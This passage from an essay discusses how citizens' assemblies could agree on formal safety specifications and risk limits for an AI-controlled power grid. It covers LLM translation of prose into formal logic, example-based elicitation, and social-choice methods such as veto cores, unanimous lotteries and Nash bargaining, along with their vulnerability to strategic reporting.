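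The mistakes can be subtle. One condition in the paper, for a function that checks whether a list contains two numbers close together, wrongly leaves out pairs of equal numbers. Plain-language explanations did not help the programmers overall, and poor ones made them less accurate but more confident. An English version beside the grid formula might have the same effect on an assembly, so a vote to approve the formula would be weak evidence that members agree with it.

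### How well language models translate

Language models have become good at translating mathematics. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had models translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Lean can check that a statement is well formed, but not that it means the same as the original. An agent based on GPT-5.2 produced well-formed translations of 87% of the statements, but two AI judges accepted only 58% as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the gap was due to real errors.

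Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, did much better without any tools. An AI judge rejected 54 of their well-formed translations, but a closer review classified only four of these as translation errors. Most of the other rejections were the judge's mistakes.

The errors that remain can be hard to spot. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how swapping the order of "for every" and "there is" can turn a substantial theorem into a trivial one that Lean still accepts. For a power grid, "for every failure there is a spare generator that can cover it" is a much weaker requirement than "there is a spare generator that can cover every failure".

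*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) describes another trap. In Lean, the least element of an empty set of natural numbers is 0 by convention. Suppose a specification defines the length of a blackout as the first minute when power is back. If power never returns, no such minute exists, so the blackout counts as lasting zero minutes.

An assembly's sentence is harder to translate than a theorem because it may have several meanings. If a controller must "reconnect the hospital and warn the town within an hour", the deadline may cover both tasks or only the warning. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) reports a test in which ChatGPT had to list every reading of five ambiguous sentences. ChatGPT found all the readings of three sentences, four of the five readings of another, and neither of the two readings of the fifth. A system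 that returns only one formula for an ambiguous sentence selects one meaning without showing the others.

Other meanings are never written down. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) argues that nobody can formally check a specification against the user's intention, because whatever is missing from the specification is probably missing from the user's description too. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, a research agenda from Microsoft, concludes that only the user can tell whether a specification is correct. In an assembly, a hundred people take the user's place, and they may have meant different things by "serious".

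### Examples instead of formulas

People seem to do better when they judge examples. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that writes several programs for the same request, finds inputs for which they give different results, and has the user choose the right one. For example, a user who wants the shared elements of two lists might have to decide whether a number that appears twice in both lists should appear twice in the answer. In a small study, 15 professional developers evaluated AI-written code correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it.

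For the grid, software could generate many definitions of a serious blackout and look for events on which they disagree, such as 49,000 homes losing power for three days in January. Assembly members say whether the event is serious, and the software discards every definition that gives the other answer. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents such a method for temporal logic. The method can start from millions of formulas and ask only about events that could happen in a given environment. Its worked example uses a simulated teacher, and an assembly may be less willing to answer as many questions.

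If each answer halves the number of candidates, 20 answers can reduce a million formulas to one. But one wrong answer discards the right formula. Boerstler and colleagues found that people wavered in about 15% of their answers on controversial kidney cases, and someone who errs that often has only a 4% chance of answering 20 questions without a mistake. The whole assembly should therefore vote on each example, and the software shouldn't discard any formulas after a close vote.

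ARIA wants tools that help stakeholders express their requirements, even when the knowledge is tacit or spread across several parties. It also wants tools that audit specifications by finding edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. For the grid, a counterexample would be an event that the specification permits and the members reject. An audit should also reveal hidden assumptions such as maintenance continuing as before.

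In its call for this work (2025), ARIA offered £14.2 million for human-computer interfaces and their supporting infrastructure. In May 2026, HASH, the software company leading the interface work, described projects in chemical and pharmaceutical supply chains, but no trial with members of the public. Siu and colleagues had already suggested two simple aids: showing example runs beside a specification, and asking people to choose between several specifications instead of approving one.

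Members can settle what counts as a serious blackout by judging examples of single events. To decide how often serious blackouts can be allowed, they have to compare whole futures, such as one with two serious blackouts a century and another with only one but bills 3% higher. If the software never presents an example involving a village, the specification may leave villages unprotected.

### Precedents and values as halfway stages

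An assembly could also record its agreement in a form between prose and formula. Ovadya's ARIA project on deliberative specifications is the obvious place to look for one. Its team at the AI & Democracy Foundation has designed or led more than 30 intensive deliberative processes for governments and public utilities. As of early December 2026, the project does not appear to have published a formal specification or a trial in which members of the public helped to write one.

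The foundation also works on Case Law for AI, which records agreement as decisions about particular cases. *Case Repositories* (2023) sets out a process in which experts, members of the public and language models assemble these precedents to guide an AI's behaviour. In *Case Law Grounding* (2023), the decision-maker retrieves similar past cases, selects those that apply and reasons from them instead of applying abstract guidelines. The paper also argues that the detail in a case can help people to reconcile their differences. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the main benefit of using cases is that detailed examples can guide an AI more specifically.

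A grid assembly might rule that the controller was wrong to cut off 30,000 rural homes for six hours to spare a steelworks, but right to do so to spare a hospital. Engineers can test a formal specification against these rulings. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it accepts correct behaviour and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. Expert reviewers rated one specification for finding the shared elements of two lists as "strong", but automated tests showed that a program could satisfy it by always returning an empty list. A specification that passes every decided case may still fail in a new situation, so the set of rulings has to keep growing.

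The Meaning Alignment Institute, another recipient of ARIA's sociotechnical funding, records what people think a decision-maker should pay attention to. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) proposes writing these considerations on values cards and linking the cards in a moral graph. Each link goes from one card to another that people judged wiser in a particular context. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) gives the example of how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A language model interviews people about the considerations behind their answers, because asking about their preferences would split them into two camps.

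For a winter power shortage, people might judge "look for those whose lives depend on electricity" wiser than "treat every home alike". Engineers would then know not to simply count homes, whereas with precedents they would have to infer this from many rulings. But the card doesn't specify how many ordinary homes should count as much as one with a ventilator. The graph is therefore most useful early, when engineers choose what to measure, while precedents are better for testing a draft formula. The assembly still has to choose the probability limit separately.

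### Should experts choose the limit?

If members can't read the formula, it is tempting to leave the number to experts. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, make a proposal of this kind for frontier AI. Companies set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so outsiders can't easily compare them, and a strict company faces pressure to match a lax one. For misuse, the paper derives a common minimum from expected harm. For each route $j$ by which an attacker might cause harm, it calculates

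$$E[H_j] = n_j \times p_j \times h_j,$$

where $n_j$ is the number of attempts per year, $p_j$ the probability of success and $h_j$ the harm per success. It then subtracts the harm expected without AI and adds up the routes.

Experts are needed for this work, but even they lack much of the data. Anterola and colleagues describe their figures for cyberattacks as illustrative and judge the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a figure. Their method also involves a value judgement, because expected harm treats one attack that kills 100 people as equal to 100 attacks that kill one each, whereas an assembly might want a steeper F-N curve. Their benchmark for a catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) comes from laws in California and New York, so elected politicians chose it.

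Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies and safety organisations of taking over decisions about acceptable risk, "subverting democratic processes". They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who held that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with quantifying the risk. But Starr also recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people per year, so experts can evidently propose a threshold and leave the decision to others.

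The history Khlaaf and West tell supports democratic control more than it supports citizens' assemblies in particular. Elected representatives, regulators and experts deliberated to set American nuclear thresholds, and none of them were chosen by lottery. An energy regulator with a clear mandate could likewise set the grid's limit, and an assembly would have to show that it adds something, such as the views of people the regulator seldom hears.

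It is reasonable for engineers to estimate the present risk and the cost of halving it, and for the assembly or regulator to choose the limit. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* similarly leaves safety norms to assemblies and the diagnosis of technical incidents to specialists, who can work faster and handle hazardous information. But engineers who estimate only the risk of blackouts above 50,000 homes have already decided that a blackout in a village doesn't count. Assembly members should therefore vote on the event, the period and the baseline before the engineers offer them a choice of limits.

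## Deciding when people still disagree

People can deliberate well, understand one another and still want different specifications. An aggregation rule then has to turn their judgements into one decision, and the choice of rule can change the result. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024), which ARIA cited in its call, gives an example with 23 voters, adapted here so that they rank three specifications for a power grid.

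| Voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second choice | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third choice | C | B | A | B | A |

The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Under instant runoff, C drops out first because it has the fewest first-place votes, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. A third method, ranked pairs, compares the options two at a time. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the method discards A's win over B, the narrowest of the three, and elects B.

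No way of combining rankings avoids the problem. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that if a rule always gives a consistent collective ranking, respects unanimous preferences and compares any two options only by how people rank those two, then one person dictates the result. An assembly should therefore agree on its rule before anyone knows the votes. AI developers have already chosen a rule, perhaps without noticing. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a common way of training on human comparisons is equivalent to a Borda count.

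### Collective consent

Markus Brill's ARIA project on aggregating safety preferences takes a different approach by asking people what they can accept as well as what they prefer. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, a September 2026 paper from the project, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues have each person rate every option and mark the acceptable ones. The result is a set of options that society consents to, which may include all of them or none. Someone chooses from this set later. One example is deciding which actions an automated energy grid may take without human approval.

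The simplest rule is an approval threshold, which admits every option that a fixed share of people accept. It applies to each option separately, so adding or removing other options makes no difference. But it depends only on how many people accept an option, not on how low the others rank it. Suppose ten people consider ten specifications, and seven accept one that keeps bills down by cutting off remote villages first. A majority threshold admits it, even though the other three, all villagers, reject it and rank the same eight specifications above it.

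The Disapproval Veto Core gives the villagers a way to stop it. Write $B_S(c)$ for the options that every member of a group $S$ prefers to option $c$, and $\mu$ for their share of all the options. The group blocks $c$ if all its members reject $c$ and

$$\mu(B_S(c)) > 1 - \frac{|S|}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of people. The villagers prefer 0.8 of the options, which exceeds $1 - 3/10 = 0.7$, so they block the specification. If one of them came to accept it, the other two would need more than 0.8 and would fail. The idea comes from the economist Hervé Moulin, who proposed in 1981 that a given percentage of voters should be able to veto the same percentage of the options.

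This protects a minority that knows what it wants instead, but it can fail a divided majority. Even if nine people out of ten reject an option, it passes unless enough of them agree on better ones. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core corrects this by comparing the group with the number of people who accept the option, $s_c$. The group now blocks $c$ if all its members reject it and

$$\frac{|S|}{s_c} > 1 - \mu(B_S(c)).$$

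With ten people and ten options, and everyone outside the group accepting the option, the two rules make these demands:

| People rejecting the option | Better options they must agree on: Disapproval Veto Core | Approval-Weighted Veto Core |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cannot block | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 |

A majority can now block an option without agreeing on anything else, but one person in ten can also block the specification she ranks last. If each of the ten people rejects a different specification and ranks it last, the weighted rule blocks all ten, even though nine people accept each one. The grid would then keep its present control room, which may be riskier than any of the ten specifications.

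Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets: 319 sets of AI-written answers to ethical questions, 600 synthetic elections, nine surveys about real elections, 60 kidney-allocation problems and 60 problems based on dilemmas for self-driving cars. In 52 of the 319 ethical cases, and in every election survey, kidney problem and driving problem, the Disapproval Veto Core admitted at least one option that most people rejected. In the median election survey, 4% of people accepted the least popular option it admitted.

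A majority threshold made the opposite mistake. It admitted options that a minority could have blocked under the Disapproval Veto Core in 50 of the ethical cases, 115 of the synthetic elections and 37 of the kidney problems, but never in the other two datasets. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core made neither mistake, as the mathematics guarantees. The more informative result is that it admitted about as many options as the majority threshold, so deadlock does not seem common in practice. However, none of the datasets concerned risk limits, and in the kidney data the researchers used a model of people's preferences to infer what they would accept.

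All these rules can also admit a disputed option even when everybody accepts another one. This happened in at least 132 of the 175 ethical cases with a unanimously accepted answer. Dong and colleagues therefore add a filter that compares options in pairs and removes the inferior ones. On the kidney problems, the filter left just over one option on average.

### Mixtures that everyone accepts

Some decisions need everyone's agreement. A grid controller might need approval from the operator, the regulator and the hospitals, each with its own minimum standard. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) look for a lottery that everyone accepts, where a lottery selects each option with a fixed probability. The April paper acknowledges ARIA's support without naming a project, but Goldberg is a member of Brill's team.

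Their example has three stakeholders and three options. Each stakeholder gives each option a value between 0 and 1 and accepts a mixture of options if its average value reaches a minimum.

| Stakeholder | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Value of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

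Every option falls below at least one stakeholder's minimum, but a mixture that uses the options with probabilities 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15 satisfies all three stakeholders. For example, the first stakeholder gets an expected value of $0.25 \times 1.0 + 0.60 \times 0.6 + 0.15 \times 0.2 = 0.64$.

Nobody has to state these values. The algorithm proposes a mixture and asks each stakeholder for a yes or no. When someone refuses, it asks that person about mixtures of two options at a time, halving the range with each answer, until it knows exactly which mixtures they accept. It then proposes a mixture that satisfies everyone whose limits it has learned, and starts again. With $n$ stakeholders, $m$ options and values stated to precision $\delta$, the number of questions grows in the worst case as

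$$O\bigl(n^2 + nm\log(1/\delta)\bigr).$$

A randomised version needs far fewer questions on average when there are many stakeholders and few options, because it rarely has to find everybody's limits. If its first guess is lucky, it needs only one question per person. But the algorithms assume that people answer consistently, and Choo and colleagues leave unreliable answers to future work. This is a serious gap, because people often changed their answers about kidney patients.

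If no acceptable mixture exists, the algorithm proves it. It can also identify a group of stakeholders whose demands are incompatible, and this group never has more members than there are options. The proof covers only the options already under consideration. More bargaining over those won't produce an agreement, but adding a new option, such as backup batteries for the hospital, might.

Whether people should accept a lottery over risky systems depends on whether their minimum applies to the average outcome or to every outcome. If the operator draws an option every day, the third stakeholder gets a value of 0.2 about six days a week and 1.0 about one day a week. This meets her minimum of 0.3 on average but falls below it on most days.

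Ordinary risk limits already apply to averages. Suppose one controller carries a yearly blackout risk of 0.3% and another 0.02%. Using the first on a quarter of days and the second on the rest gives a risk of about 0.09%, which meets a limit of 0.1%. But on a quarter of days the operator knowingly runs a controller that would fail the limit by itself, although a safer one is available. A patient harmed on such a day has a grievance that someone harmed by bad luck does not. Frequent draws at least spread the risk, whereas after a single draw at installation the losers may live with the result for years. A lottery is therefore easier to justify if operators draw often and first remove every option that breaches somebody's absolute limit. In the example above, treating all three minimums as absolute would leave no options to draw from.

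### Nash bargaining

Nash's bargaining solution maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no agreement. Suppose a steelworks and a hospital divide 10 units of reserve power. If neither would get anything without an agreement, the steelworks' share $x$ maximises $x(10-x)$, and each gets 5. If the steelworks would get 4 units without one and the hospital still nothing, $x$ maximises $(x-4)(10-x)$, so the steelworks gets 7 and the hospital gets 3.

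Only this solution meets all four conditions listed in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025). No party could gain more without another losing, and parties in identical positions are treated identically. The solution does not change when someone removes options that were not chosen. It also does not depend on the scale on which each party measures its gains, so nobody has to decide whether a unit of gain matters more to the hospital than to the steelworks.

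But choosing the baseline is itself a political decision. The steelworks might have its 4 units because of an old supply contract, and a regulator who cancelled that contract before the talks would move 2 units to the hospital. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that designers must specify the baseline but usually leave it implicit.

Other formulas have the same problem. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, and the egalitarian solution maximises the smallest gain. Both also give 7 and 3 in this example. The solutions differ when one party is more averse to risk. In a case from the same paper, one party values a share $x$ at $x$, and the other values the remainder at $\sqrt{1-x}$, so each extra bit is worth less to her than the last. The Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions give this more cautious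 party about 38%, and Nash's gives her only a third, which is awkward for a rule meant to settle safety specifications.

But negotiating without a formula has drawbacks too. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) notes that people anchor on the first offer and often settle early, which leaves both sides with a much worse deal than they could have reached. A computed solution could show them a better deal, if they can agree on the baseline.

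### Strategic answers

All three methods depend on what people report, and people with a stake in the outcome may report dishonestly. Dong and colleagues assume truthful voters, and Choo and colleagues deliberately leave out strategic behaviour. Under the Disapproval Veto Core, three villagers who find a specification tolerable can block it by marking it unacceptable and agreeing to rank it last. The rule limits how many specifications they can block this way. If everyone else accepts everything, three people out of ten can block two of the ten specifications, or four under the weighted version.

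In the lottery, the third stakeholder could raise the smallest acceptable share of her favourite option from 12.5% to 22.5% by claiming to need 0.38 instead of 0.3. If she claimed 0.4, no mixture would satisfy everyone, and the algorithm would correctly prove that the stated demands are incompatible, even though the real demands are compatible. In Nash bargaining, the steelworks can falsely claim to have an alternative supply worth 4 units. The best defence against this is to require evidence, such as a signed contract, or to fix the baseline by law.

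People may also exaggerate how much they care. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) show how this can distort a rule that maximises the sum of everyone's stated rewards. They simulated an inspector who could watch only one of five warehouses at a time. Each of five parties cared about a different warehouse, and the parties stated their losses on different scales. The rule almost ignored one party and produced a Gini index of inequality of 0.44, where 0 means everyone does equally well.

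Their alternative uses only each party's ranking of the possible policies. It selects a policy that each party prefers to at least a certain share of all the policies, and makes that share as large as possible. They prove that the share can always be at least 37%. In the simulation, inequality fell to 0.02. A party can't change the result by multiplying its stated losses by ten, but it might by lying about its ranking.

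Conitzer and colleagues note that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards dishonesty, but that taking the median resists it when people are choosing a single number. If three people rate something 3, 6 and 6, the average is 5, and the first person can pull it down to 4 by answering 0. The median stays at 6. Once an assembly has settled the event, the period and the baseline, each member could write down a risk limit and the assembly could adopt the median. A steelworks that wanted a limit of one in 500 would gain nothing by writing one in 10. But a minority could not veto the result, however strongly it objected.

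### Who writes the menu

The veto cores measure a group's power as a share of the options, so whoever writes the options can change that power. Suppose the steelworks adds two slightly worse copies of the specification that would cut off the villages. The villagers still prefer eight options to the original, but now out of 12. That share is 0.67, less than the 0.7 they need to block the original, so it passes. Under the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, the steelworks would have to add four copies to get the same result.

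Some voting rules, including the one in the Habermas Machine, ignore copies of a statement. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, think this is the wrong way to handle copies. Suppose a language model writes 99 neutral statements, which people regard as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, it wins under a rule that ignores copies. Under a veto core, the 99 neutral statements count separately, so even a small minority can block the insult.

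They propose drawing the options at random from a distribution that people have accepted beforehand. For example, a language model could write each option from the point of view of a randomly chosen member of the population. The steelworks could no longer add copies at will, but it would have a reason to influence the model.

A subtler problem with numerical limits is that what a minority can block depends on how the options are spaced. Suppose the menu contains every yearly risk from one in 10,000 to one in 100, and 30% of the assembly wants the risk as low as possible. If the software spaces the options evenly, this group can block limits looser than about one in 140. If it uses a logarithmic scale, as engineers often do with small probabilities, the group can block limits looser than about one in 400. Few members would notice the difference on a form. The median avoids this too, because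 the middle answer is the same on either scale.

Adding options can also change how much weight people's preferences carry. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) retell an example in which four of five children prefer a plan that gives each of them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, but the fifth child dies under it. A rule needs to account for the size of these stakes. One of their solutions scores each person's worst option on the menu as 0 and the best as 1, and adds up the scores.

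But suppose the hospital values specifications A and B at 10 and 6, and the steelworks values them at 5 and 10. A and B then tie. If the steelworks adds a third specification, worth 0 to the hospital and 5 to itself, the hospital's score for B rises from 0 to 0.6, and B wins. Peitler and Schlag's other solution calculates each person's scores over every conceivable option. This prevents the trick, but someone must still decide which options are conceivable.

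Nash's solution and the lotteries are less vulnerable to padding. Adding an option that nobody would choose doesn't change Nash's result. It also can't make an acceptable mixture impossible, because the mixture can give that option a probability of zero. Leaving out good options harms every method, so stakeholders should be able to add their own.

### Who counts

Conitzer and colleagues start with everyone the system affects, and suggest that dedicated representatives speak for those who can't easily state their preferences, such as small children. But it is rarely obvious who is affected. A blackout affects commuters and tourists as well as the households on the network, and a maintenance decision affects people who will move to the area in ten years.

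Each method gives someone a reason to change who takes part. If the organisers invite five more people who accept the specification that would cut off the villages, the three villagers become a fifth of the assembly and can no longer block it under the Disapproval Veto Core. They can still block it under the weighted version, since $3/12$ exceeds 0.2. With unanimous lotteries, any new stakeholder can make agreement impossible, which tempts organisers to keep difficult people out. In Nash bargaining, a party can gain by splitting up. If the steelworks negotiates as two companies and nobody has a fallback, each of the three parties gets a third of the 10 units, and the steelworks' total rises from 5 to 6.7.

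Choosing members by lottery from a population fixed in advance is a good defence for the veto cores. It works less well for villagers who make up 1% of the country and bear most of the risk. A representative assembly of 100 might include only one of them, who could block very little alone. The organisers could reserve more seats for the people most exposed, but they would then have to defend giving some citizens more votes than others.

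Sometimes people can avoid making a single decision for everyone. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of diners who split up and go to different restaurants. Two regions with separate networks could adopt different risk limits, but neighbours on the same line have to share a controller.
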